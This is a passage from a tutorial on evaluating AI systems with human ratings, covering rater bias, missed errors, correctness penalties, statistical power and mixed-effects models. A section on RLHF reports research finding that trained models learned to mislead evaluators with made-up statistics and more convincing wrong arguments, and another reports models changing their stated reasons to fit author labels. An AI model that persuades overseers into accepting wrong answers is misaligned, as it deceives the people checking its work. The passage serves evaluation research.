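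Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied whether people explain their judgments in recognizable ways. They used two collections of judgments about pairs of sentences, each with explanations from four people. In one, the four people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One person wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words like "might" and most often wrote in the first person.

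Chen and colleagues then trained a program to identify which of the four people had made a judgment, using the decision and the explanation while reducing the influence of the sentences themselves. The program was right about 57% of the time from a single judgment, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 judgments by the same person.

Some of that success may come from people's habits in making decisions, since one person chose "contradiction" more often than the others. The tasks weren't ratings of chatbot answers, but people who rate chatbots probably have such habits too, and a few comments from one rater won't reveal them.

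A rater's habits can distort a comparison between two systems if the rater explains more scores for one than for the other. Suppose one rater calls almost everything vague and explains more of B's scores than A's. The code "vague" would then be more common for B even if the two systems wrote equally vague answers. Counting codes separately for each rater guards against this. In the invented table below, each rater has explained 20 clarity scores of 4 for each system.

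| | A: hard wording | A: vague | B: hard wording | B: vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Rater 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Rater 3 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total of 60 | 34 | 8 | 9 | 29 |

Rater 3 complains more than rater 2 about both systems, but all three raters complain mainly about A's wording and B's vagueness. This agreement is much better evidence than the totals alone, which a single unusual rater could have produced.

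### Returning to disputed scores

When one rater gives an answer a 2 and another gives it a 5, the evaluator can show each of them the other's reason and ask whether they would change their score, since one of them may have missed an error or misread the question. Hwang and colleagues tested a similar procedure, but with a language model as the other judge.

The experts and the model had each marked paragraphs in research reports as irrelevant to the question. Hwang and colleagues chose 20 questions with especially large differences between the experts' and the model's overall scores, which gave them 151 disagreements about relevance. For each one, the expert saw the passage again, along with the model's reasoning if available. The expert could keep the original judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

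The experts wrote half of the questions themselves, about subjects they knew intimately. For the other half, they chose topics in or near their own field but didn't write the questions. They kept their own judgment only 15% to 17% of the time for both halves. They switched to the model's judgment more often on questions they hadn't written, and called the difference subjective more often on their own questions.

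Hwang and colleagues think the model's reasoning cleared up details for experts who knew the topic less well. That is plausible, but these experts may also have found a confident explanation harder to resist when they were less sure. Some may have changed their minds just because they read the passage again. The study can't separate this from the model's influence, because the experts always knew the model had disagreed with them.

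The difference between the two kinds of question was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The test assumes that the 151 decisions were independent, but at most five people made them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

For A and B, the evaluator should therefore use the first scores for the main comparison and report the revised ones separately. A rater's change of mind doesn't prove that the first score was wrong. The option to call a difference subjective is worth copying, because without it, raters whose tastes differ must give in or appear stubborn.

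Evaluators can also use raters' comments to trace disagreements to a particular system. In another part of the study, 15 researchers checked whether cited sources supported 80 claims, and they agreed with the language model 69% of the time. They often said that claims from one system, Elicit, were confusing. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75%.

### When a stated reason misleads

A rater can give a respectable-sounding reason for a score that differs from what influenced it. For example, someone who likes an answer's confident tone might explain a high score by praising the answer's logic. The rater may do this honestly, because people don't always know what influenced them.

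Haverals and Martin showed that information outside a text can change people's choices. They gave 556 people pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style, such as science fiction. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the passages were labeled with the correct authors, and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be Queneau's.

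The participants didn't explain their choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have mentioned the labels. An evaluator could find out by repeating it and asking for reasons.

Haverals and Martin collected reasons from AI models, which wrote them after choosing. Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. In a second experiment, 14 models explained their choices under both sets of labels, producing 5,846 pairs of explanations. The models changed their choice in about a third of the pairs, and in 96% of those cases at least one of their arguments also changed sides.

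For example, models praised the phonetic spelling in a passage of Cockney dialect when the label named a human author, but one model called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when the label named an AI. Models reversed their arguments about whether a text followed a formal rule 30% of the time, although the text was the same and anyone could check it against the rule. They reversed their arguments about clarity only 9% of the time.

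These models evidently produced reasons to suit their choices. The finding doesn't show how people would behave. They might mention the label, stick to their standards, or produce reasons to suit their choices as the models did.

Reading reasons for or against an answer can also change how people score it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible an answer to an everyday question was. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was "bedroom". Some raters also saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, such as that a bedroom is private. Others saw an argument against it, such as that people often share bedrooms.

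Answers to questions about social situations averaged 3.33 with a favourable argument and 2.28 with an unfavourable one. For general common-sense questions, the averages were 3.39 and 2.62. One short paragraph therefore changed the average rating by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, about eight to ten times the gap between systems A and B.

The favourable arguments raised the average rating for wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered it for correct ones by 0.26 to 0.44, compared with ratings that other people had given earlier without seeing any argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Differences between the two groups of raters could also have contributed.

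Unlike the human raters, the 17 AI models in the study gave higher ratings, on average, to both correct and wrong answers when they were shown favourable arguments. Evaluators therefore can't use AI models to find out how reasons affect human raters.

Raters of A and B shouldn't see anyone else's reasons, human or AI, until they have given their first scores. If the evaluator later shows them reasons about a disputed answer, these should include arguments on both sides. Showing both sides is fairer than showing only one, but it isn't neutral. In Palta and colleagues' study, it still lowered people's average rating by 0.35 to 0.41 points.

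### Testing whether a reason drove the score

The best test is to change only what raters complained about. Suppose raters criticized 20 of system A's answers for unexplained terms. The evaluator makes two edited versions of each answer. One explains the term in a few plain words, and the other makes a change of similar length elsewhere that shouldn't affect clarity. New raters then score the answers, each seeing only one version of any answer. Here are some invented results.

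| Version | Mean clarity |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 |
| Term explained | 4.6 |
| Unrelated edit | 4.1 |

If there were enough raters that a half-point difference would be unlikely by chance, this would be good evidence that unexplained terms lowered the clarity scores. All three versions need new scores. The old ones would be a poor comparison because the evaluator picked these answers for the complaints about them, and answers picked that way often score somewhat higher the next time even without any changes.

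The experiment shows how the term affects readers on average. It can't prove that the term caused one person's rating of 4, since that person might have been tired or disliked the topic.

An easier check is whether a rater's stated reason predicts their scores on other answers. If a rater complains about technical terms, their clarity scores should be lower for answers with many such terms, including answers they never commented on. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. They had AI models and people score answers on 12 qualities, then trained a program to predict from those scores which of two answers people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the most useful predictors.

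Like the correlations in a pilot, such predictions can't separate qualities that usually occur together, such as being correct and sounding right.

Another useful test is to change a feature of the answers that raters never mention and see whether the scores change. If adding headings raises the scores for logic but no rater gives headings as a reason, the coded reasons can still help a developer find confusing sentences, but they don't fully explain why one system scored higher than the other.

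## Why close ratings can go with a wide accuracy gap

System A gets 82 of the 100 invented questions right and system B gets 61, yet the raters score them only a tenth of a point apart. Even careful raters could produce this result. The rating gap depends on how often each system is wrong and how many points raters deduct for a wrong answer.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose that right answers average 4.40 and wrong answers average 3.90, whichever system wrote them. The difference of 0.50 is the penalty for being wrong. A system that made no mistakes would average 4.40, and mistakes lower that average in proportion to how common they are:

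mean rating = rating of right answers − share of wrong answers × penalty

- System A: 4.40 − 0.18 × 0.50 = 4.31
- System B: 4.40 − 0.39 × 0.50 = 4.205

When we subtract the second line from the first, the 4.40 cancels out:

rating gap = accuracy gap × penalty = 0.21 × 0.50 = 0.105

With a penalty of 2.0, the same accuracy gap would produce a rating gap of 0.42. The largest possible penalty is 4 points, which would require raters to give every right answer a 5 on every dimension and every wrong answer a 1. Even then, the two systems' ratings would differ by only 0.84 points.

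Another way to see this is to sort the questions by which system got them right.

| Invented example | Questions | A's rating minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 0 |
| Only A right | 27 | +0.50 |
| Only B right | 6 | −0.50 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 |

The whole rating gap comes from the 33 questions in the middle two rows, and the 6 that only B got right cancel some of it: (27 × 0.50 − 6 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.105. The other 67 questions show no difference, so including them lowers the average.

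The formula assumes that the average rating of a right answer is the same for both systems, as is the average rating of a wrong answer. This is rarely true of real systems. If B writes in a better style and all its answers score 0.1 higher, its mean rises to 4.305 and the gap in mean ratings almost disappears. Each rating is the mean of five dimensions, so an advantage of half a point on clarity alone would add that 0.1. With an overall advantage of 0.2, B would have the higher mean despite making more than twice as many mistakes.

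B could also catch up through more convincing wrong answers alone. If those answers averaged 4.17 instead of 3.90, both systems would have a mean rating of 4.31.

### Splitting the ratings by correctness

The evaluator can measure the penalty without collecting new data, since every answer already has ratings and is marked right or wrong. Here are some invented averages for the two systems' answers, with the rating gap the formula gives for each dimension.

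| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Penalty | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Interpretation | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Domain knowledge | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Logic | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Clarity | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the five | 4.40 | 3.90 | 0.50 | 0.105 |

Wrong answers lose most on domain knowledge, but averaging the five dimensions hides much of that loss.

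The 1.2-point penalty on domain knowledge could have arisen in two ways. Raters may have taken a little over a point off nearly every wrong answer, or they may have noticed 40% of the errors, taken 3 points off for those, and taken nothing off for the rest. The individual scores show which happened. In the first case, most wrong answers have a 3. In the second, some have a 1 or a 2, and the others have the same 4s and 5s as right answers.

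If it was the second, the evaluator can estimate how much better raters or a different summary would help.

| Change | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Raters notice every error | 0.18 |
| The report gives domain knowledge separately | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.63 |

These estimates assume that the other four scores stay the same. In this example, perfect raters would widen the overall gap by less than a tenth of a point, because those four scores would still dilute the difference in accuracy.

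The split doesn't isolate the effect of the error, because systems tend to fail on hard questions, where their explanations may also be worse. Part of the 0.50 may therefore be due to the difficulty of the questions.

### Raters miss errors

People notice fewer errors in a confident answer. Hosking and colleagues tested this with 1,500 texts such as news summaries and how-to guides. The language model wrote some of them under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple words. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

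The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, possibly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The comparison excludes the model's refusals to answer, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

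The researchers concede that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, but the result suggests that a system that sounds unsure can lose points for errors it didn't make.

An evaluator can test for this by writing the same false answer in two tones, such as "Pasta cooks faster in the mountains" and "I think pasta might cook a bit faster in the mountains", and showing each version to different raters. If fewer raters catch the error in the confident version, tone is affecting the ratings.

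The planted errors in *Style Over Substance* give an idea of how often raters miss errors. The cleanest comparison is between two kinds of answer, both about 100 words long and in good English, one true and the other with several major errors. The Elo ratings that Wu and Aji report imply that online workers would prefer the true answer about 59% of the time, and the more highly educated raters about 83%. When the false answer has only one minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, the workers would prefer the true answer just 52% of the time.

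Length could matter more to the workers than accuracy. They rated long answers with several major errors above true answers half as long, by a margin that implies they would prefer the false answer 58% of the time. These workers had good records on the site and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice, so they weren't just rushing.

#### Training on people's approval

Developers often use people's judgments to train a model, and this can make its errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program learns to predict which answers people will like, and the model then learns to write answers that the program scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training.

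In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and they could run it. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Passages, general training | Passages, task-specific training | Programming |
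|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs people accepted, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs people accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. To keep the comparison fair, the last two rows count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

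The evaluators' comments show some of what training changed. The original models sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed their errors. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The training shrank the penalty in the formula. If people accept 80% of right answers both before and after the task-specific training, the penalty, now measured as a difference in acceptance, falls from 39 percentage points to 15. Two systems with an accuracy gap of 21 points would differ in acceptance by about 8 points before the training and 3 after it.

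The time limit probably led the evaluators to make more errors. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The programming result is also less direct, because that model was trained to pass the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. But evaluators spent about as long on the models' outputs before training as after, so lower effort doesn't explain the change.

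#### Newer models

All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. There is less evidence on how people rate newer models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), nine people from a university read conversations with GPT-5.4-mini that began with an ambiguous question. One question in the paper's collection is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake.

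The readers were shown what the asker had meant but not the correct answer. They accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that a simulated user, a language model, had rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the asker had meant. The sample is tiny, but people evidently still overlook such conflicts even when shown the asker's meaning.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) used language models, rather than people, as judges. Inserting true but disruptive statements into the reasoning behind an answer made almost all the judges accept fewer answers. Smooth reasoning therefore seems to make judges more likely to accept wrong answers, though people may react differently.

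The simplest check for missed errors is to ask raters, after they score an answer, whether they think it is correct, and compare their replies with the answer key. Another check is to have them score domain knowledge again while looking at the key. Raters in the LLMEval study did give lower scores when they had hints.

### The form has no place for correctness

Raters may notice an error and still give a high score because the form covers other things. This happened, for example, with the answer about salting icy steps at −30 °C.

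The raters' written reasons can show whether they noticed the errors. A comment such as "wrong, but nicely explained" next to a 5 for clarity shows that the rater caught the error but had no rating dimension to record it in. If the reasons raters give for their scores on wrong answers never mention a mistake, they probably missed the mistakes.

Adding a question about correctness helps only if raters can answer it. Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the online workers rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short true answers at 963, which implies they would pick the true answer as more accurate about 51% of the time. The more educated raters did much better, though not perfectly.

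For A and B, splitting the ratings by dimension helps show where the problem is. If the domain knowledge penalty is large but the overall penalty is small, the problem is in how the evaluator combines the scores. If both are small, adding an item to the form probably won't help if the same general readers fill it in.

### Wrong answers share most qualities of right ones

One word can make an answer wrong. If system B explains correctly that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, but then writes that food needs a "shorter" cooking time there instead of a "longer" one, most of the text is still relevant and easy to read. Even a rater who catches the mistake has little reason to lower the scores for relevance or clarity.

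To measure this, the evaluator can reverse the planted-fault test by correcting B's 39 wrong answers with as few changes as possible and having new raters score both versions. The question, the style and most of the content stay the same, so the difference in scores is how much raters lower their scores for the error itself. Because both versions answer the same question, the tendency of systems to fail on harder questions, discussed earlier, doesn't distort the comparison.

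A right answer can also come with a poor explanation. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained their models to be correct instead of to win approval. Accuracy rose, but the share of outputs that people accepted rose only slightly or fell. On the questions about passages, the training didn't reward better explanations, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and people often chose "unsure".

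This is close to the situation of A and B, with a real gain in accuracy that people hardly noticed. The experiment used only 160 questions per task, and people had little time, but it shows that more accurate answers don't automatically become more persuasive.

### Scores crowd near the top

If raters give almost every answer a 4 or a 5, they have little room to penalize one. A rater might consider one answer clearly better than another and still give both a 5, because both are good. Others may avoid low scores out of politeness. If nobody goes below 3, the largest penalty is 2 points, and the gap between A and B can't exceed 0.42.

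Counting how often raters used each score shows whether the scores are crowded together. To check whether the crowding hides differences between answers, the evaluator can take the 33 questions that only one system got right and have raters compare the two answers side by side. Suppose they prefer the right answer on 28 of these questions but had given both answers the same score on 20 of those 28. On those 20, the raters could evidently see a difference that the scale didn't record.

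If raters can't choose the right answer in a direct comparison either, crowded ratings aren't the main problem, and adding points to the scale won't help.

### The ratings and the accuracy come from different questions

A published comparison may measure accuracy on an exam but collect ratings on everyday conversations. Two systems that differ widely on hard exam questions may both get nearly all everyday questions right. If A is right on 95% of the everyday questions and B on 93%, even a 2-point penalty for each wrong answer produces a gap of only 0.04 points between their average ratings.

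Rankings can also differ sharply between the two kinds of question. The model that participants in the HUMAINE study ranked first was 13th on HELM, a collection of automatically scored tests.

Evaluators can check for this by grading the accuracy of the same answers that the raters read. If there is no answer key, a specialist can check a random sample. A and B answered the same 100 questions for both measures, so this cause can't explain their result.

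This problem is worse in satisfaction surveys, because each person has asked different questions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat products, recruited mainly through online technology communities. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

These figures are weak evidence that people can't tell the leading products apart, because only 45, 139 and 40 people rated them, and they rated products they had chosen to use. People who disliked a product may have stopped using it, which would push its average up. Past experience mattered more than the choice of product. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, compared with 2.82 from those who had started with another product.

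Awan and colleagues also can't rule out that the five-point scale compressed real differences, and they didn't measure accuracy. The survey does show that users mind errors when they notice them. When asked what frustrated them most, 38 of 170 people mentioned made-up facts or sources, more than named any other problem.

### Evidence that ratings follow correctness

Some studies find that correctness matters a great deal to raters. Kamoda and colleagues had people score long answers to forum questions for factual correctness, amount of information and formality, and rate each answer's overall acceptability from 0 to 3. They then calculated how much each quality contributed to acceptability.

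Going from the best to the worst score for factual correctness lowered acceptability by about 2.05 points, compared with 0.74 for amount of information and 0.34 for formality. These raters had passed several rounds of selection and could consult ten web pages for each question, so they were better equipped to catch errors than most raters.

Two other studies reached nearly the opposite result. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts and another group score the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

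*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used software scores for nine qualities to predict which of two long answers people had preferred. In a sample of 5,074 pairs, the weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and only 0.05 for factual correctness.

The studies differ in who judged the facts, which may explain much of the disagreement.

| | Who judged whether the facts were right | How much it counted |
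|---|---|---|
| Kamoda and colleagues | The same people who gave the overall score | More than the other two qualities combined |
| Hosking and colleagues | Other crowdworkers | Much less than refusing to answer |
| Jahan and colleagues | Software | Almost nothing |

A rater who misses an error will score the answer high both for facts and overall. Kamoda and colleagues' result therefore shows that people care about the errors they notice. In the other two studies, the overall judgment came from people who may not have noticed the errors. So people may care about accuracy and still fail to rate accurate answers higher, because they often can't spot the errors in the others.

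That explanation fits all three results, but others are possible. A halo effect could have inflated the first result, since the same people gave all the scores. Software mistakes could have shrunk the third. About 70% of the pairs that Jahan and colleagues sampled came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where few voters set out to check facts. Their model also gave relevance a negative weight, which would mean people disliked relevant answers, so its individual weights aren't very trustworthy.

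Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide more recent evidence in favour of ratings. Their readers compared 96 pairs of final answers and had a preference in 57 of them. In 41 of those (72%), they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. The margin of error is wide, from 59% to 82%, but even the lower end is better than chance.

However, a language model gave those correctness scores by comparing each answer with a reference. It also took points off for omissions and rewarded extra depth, which readers may like for other reasons. Readers called the answers equally good in 39 of the 96 pairs. Across all 96 pairs, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 43% of the time and the lower-scoring one 17% of the time. Preferences follow correctness here, but loosely enough that two systems could differ in accuracy and still get similar ratings.

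### When close ratings are right

The ratings of A and B may be close because the systems explain things equally well. Suppose a user asks both what €1,000 grows to in three years at 5% interest a year. Both explain that you multiply the amount by 1.05 three times. A gives the right answer, €1,157.63, but B swaps two digits and gives €1,175.63.

The two answers are almost equally helpful to someone who wants to learn how compound interest works, but someone who needs to know what a savings account will pay out should use A. If most of B's errors are slips like this one, the ratings fairly measure the explanations and the accuracy figures fairly measure the final answers.

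Before accepting this, the evaluator should read B's 39 wrong answers. Some may turn out to be right, as happened in the physics tests, where answer keys and marking programs were flawed. If 12 are right, B's accuracy is 73%, and the gap to explain shrinks from 21 percentage points to 9. Reading the rest will show whether B usually made a slip at the end or misunderstood the subject from the start.

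A better test is to see what readers can do with the explanations. The evaluator could give one group of beginners A's explanation of compound interest and another group B's, then ask both to work out a new example. If the groups do equally well over many such topics, the systems explain equally well and the close ratings are correct.

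## Is the difference larger than the noise?

In the invented study, system A's mean rating was 0.105 points higher than system B's. The evaluator can use the existing ratings to estimate how much that gap would vary if the study were repeated dozens of times with new questions and raters.

### The standard error for A and B

For each question, the evaluator subtracts B's mean rating from A's. A might be 1.2 points ahead on the pasta question and 0.7 behind on the stale bread question. The 100 differences average 0.105. Suppose their standard deviation, which measures their spread around that average, is 0.90.

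The *standard error* is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if someone repeated the study with new questions or raters. For an average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations:

standard error = 0.90 / √100 = 0.09

In about 95% of studies, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 0.105 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or about −0.07 to 0.28. A could be better by more than a quarter of a point, the two could be equal, or B could be slightly better.

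*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends these formulas for tests of language models. They assume that the 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have asked. Few people care only about these 100 questions, but anyone who does doesn't need to allow for the uncertainty from sampling them.

The accuracy gap is much clearer. A got 82 questions right and B got 61. If we treat these as two independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap of 21 percentage points runs from about 9 to 33, which excludes zero. Comparing the systems question by question narrows the interval to about 11 to 31. A alone was right on 27 questions and B alone on 6. A split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000 if the systems were equally accurate.

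The same 100 questions are enough to settle one comparison but not the other because ratings vary with style, length, digressions and the raters' moods as well as correctness. If raters did nothing except take half a point off each wrong answer, the standard deviation of the differences would be 0.27 instead of 0.90, and a gap of 0.105 would be easy to detect.

#### Why both systems should answer the same questions

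The calculation above is a *paired* comparison: it compares the two systems on each question. Suppose each system's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.90 across questions. If the evaluator had given each system a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the gap would have been √(0.09² + 0.09²), or 0.127. This standard error is larger because one system might have received easier questions.

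When both systems answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both ratings, and subtracting one rating from the other removes much of that effect. If the two systems' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.09. An unpaired study would need twice as many questions per system to be as precise. Miller calls the reduction in noise from pairing "free" because the evaluator already has the data.

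### Power

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. "Detects" usually means that the result is statistically significant at the 5% level: if the systems were equally good, fewer than 5% of studies would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. If A's true lead is 0.105, a study with 100 questions has about 21% power, so roughly four in five such studies would fail to detect the lead.

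Researchers often aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions this requires:

questions = (2.80 × standard deviation / difference)² = (2.80 × 0.90 / 0.105)² = 24² = 576

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions, or 2,304.

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. With a standard error of 0.09, only a gap above about 0.18 counts as significant. If the true gap is 0.105, the studies that find a significant gap will report an average of about 0.23, more than twice the real one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns that this can distort a whole field if researchers publish only their significant results. A small study can even find a significant difference in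 the wrong direction.

Card and colleagues also advise against calculating a finished study's statistical power from the difference it observed. The 576 above is a useful illustration, but someone planning a real study should use the smallest difference that would matter to them, because the observed 0.105 might be mostly noise.

### Raters are a sample too

The analysis so far assumes that the three raters represent all readers. A strict rater who takes half a point off every answer doesn't change the difference between the systems, because both lose the same amount. But one rater may like B's short sentences and another A's technical terms, and these tastes affect the difference on every question they score.

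Suppose one rater puts A ahead by about 0.26 points, another puts A ahead by 0.10, and the third puts B ahead by 0.05. If leanings vary among readers with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average leaning of three raters has a standard error of 0.15 / √3, or 0.087. It combines with the error from the questions as a sum of squares:

√(0.09² + 0.087²) = 0.125

The interval for the gap widens to about −0.14 to 0.35. Adding questions shrinks the 0.09 but not the 0.087, because the same three people would be rating the longer list. The table shows the effect on power, assuming that three people rate each question regardless of the total number of raters.

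| Questions | Raters in all | Standard error | Power to detect a gap of 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.125 | 13% |
| 576 | 3 | 0.094 | 20% |
| Unlimited | 3 | 0.087 | 23% |
| 100 | 32 | 0.094 | 20% |
| 576 | 32 | 0.046 | 63% |
| 1,152 | 32 | 0.0375 | 80% |

With three raters, the 576 questions that appeared to be enough for 80% power give only 20%. Adding raters alone doesn't help much either, so the evaluator needs both more questions and more raters.

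The standard deviation of 0.15 comes from only three people, which is far too few to show how much readers in general differ. Even if each person's leaning were measured perfectly, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.94. An evaluator with only three raters should therefore report the gap for each rater separately and limit the conclusion to those three.

### Ratings that aren't independent

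The 300 ratings each system received are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the standard error too small. Suppose the difference between one rater's scores for the two systems has a standard deviation of 1.2 across questions. Dividing 1.2 by √300 gives a standard error of 0.069, little more than half the correct 0.125. An evaluator who used 0.069 to compare two equally good systems would find a "significant" difference about 28% of the time instead of 5%.

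Treating every rating as independent counts the same information more than once. Three ratings of one answer all depend on how good that answer is, and 100 ratings by one person all depend on that person's taste.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often standard tests find a significant difference between systems that are equally good. They had 60 people score news summaries written by five sources, four of them computer programs, and used the scores to simulate studies with no real difference between systems. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three judgments per summary. When only three people did all the judging, the tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies. With 60 people, the rate was still around 8%.

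Readers of published studies often can't tell whether this problem applies. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described who rated what. Without that description, "three ratings per summary" could mean three raters in total or several hundred.

#### Mixed-effects models

The usual remedy is a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of several parts:

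rating = system's average + effect of the question + rater's strictness + rater's leaning + leftover noise

The system's average is the *fixed effect*, the quantity the evaluator wants to compare. The question and rater parts are *random effects*. The model treats these questions and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. The uncertainty of the comparison includes variation from both questions and raters, as the 0.125 does. Steen and Markert's model also lets each system do better on some articles than on others. It predicts the chance of each score, so the step from 2 to 3 doesn't have to be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

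A mixed-effects model can't make up for having too few raters. With three raters, it has to estimate the spread of their leanings from only three values, so the estimate will be as poor as the one above.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, to separate how hateful an online comment is from how severe each rater is. This is useful when different raters see different answers, because an answer given to a strict rater would otherwise look worse than it is. However, the basic model gives each rater a single severity for all answers, so it needs an extra term to account for a rater's leaning towards one system.

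A simpler solution is to average the ratings until the observations are independent. If 20 separate groups of three raters each judge a different set of questions, the evaluator can calculate one gap per group and analyze those 20 numbers with an ordinary test. The evaluator has to plan this from the start, because it won't work if raters can pick as many answers as they like from any set.

Questions can also be related to one another. In some reading tests, several questions refer to one passage, so a system that misreads the passage may miss all of them. Miller found that adjusting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If 20 of the questions for A and B were about cooking at altitude, the standard error would need the same kind of adjustment.

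### More questions or more raters?

Four studies have tried to work out how best to spend a limited number of ratings, and at first sight their advice conflicts.

Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at a 2019 conference on language processing. Most of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. Card and colleagues simulated such studies, using larger collections of ratings to estimate how much items and raters vary. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 items give adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, nearly eight times the gap between A and B. Even when raters and items varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items. They recommend larger studies,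 particularly ones with more raters per item.

Steen and Markert recommend one rating per item. In their simulations, giving each rater a separate set of articles always had more statistical power than having several raters judge the same articles, for the same total number of judgments.

That last condition explains most of the conflict. In Card and colleagues' simulations, going from three raters per item to ten adds power both by more than tripling the number of ratings and by bringing in new people. Steen and Markert hold the number of ratings fixed, so rating one article a second time means leaving another unrated. Rating the new article helps more because it reduces the noise from both articles and ratings.

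Miller's calculations for accuracy tests follow the same logic. Language models can answer a question differently each time, so averaging several answers to each question gives a steadier score. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, while adding new questions can keep reducing it toward zero.

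Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. But their goal was different. They simulated two models that predict how people will rate something, such as how toxic an online comment is, and measured how far each prediction was from people's average rating.

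When a study judges models by how closely they predict the average rating, adding more comments doesn't make up for a poor estimate of that average. Suppose a large group of readers would rate a comment 2.0 for toxicity, and one model predicts 2.0 and the other 2.4. If the three raters in the study happen to average 2.4, the worse model looks perfect. Errors in either direction make the better model look worse than it is, which shrinks the apparent difference between the models. In the comparison of A and B, by contrast, a rating that is too high on one question can cancel one that is too low on another.

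Homan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they counted only which model came closer on each item, using the budget for more items worked better than using it for more ratings per item.

They also treated every rating as independent, even though the same person usually rates many items, and they name this as a key limitation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix it in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings in two ways, either keeping each group of raters together across the comments they had judged or drawing raters separately for each comment.

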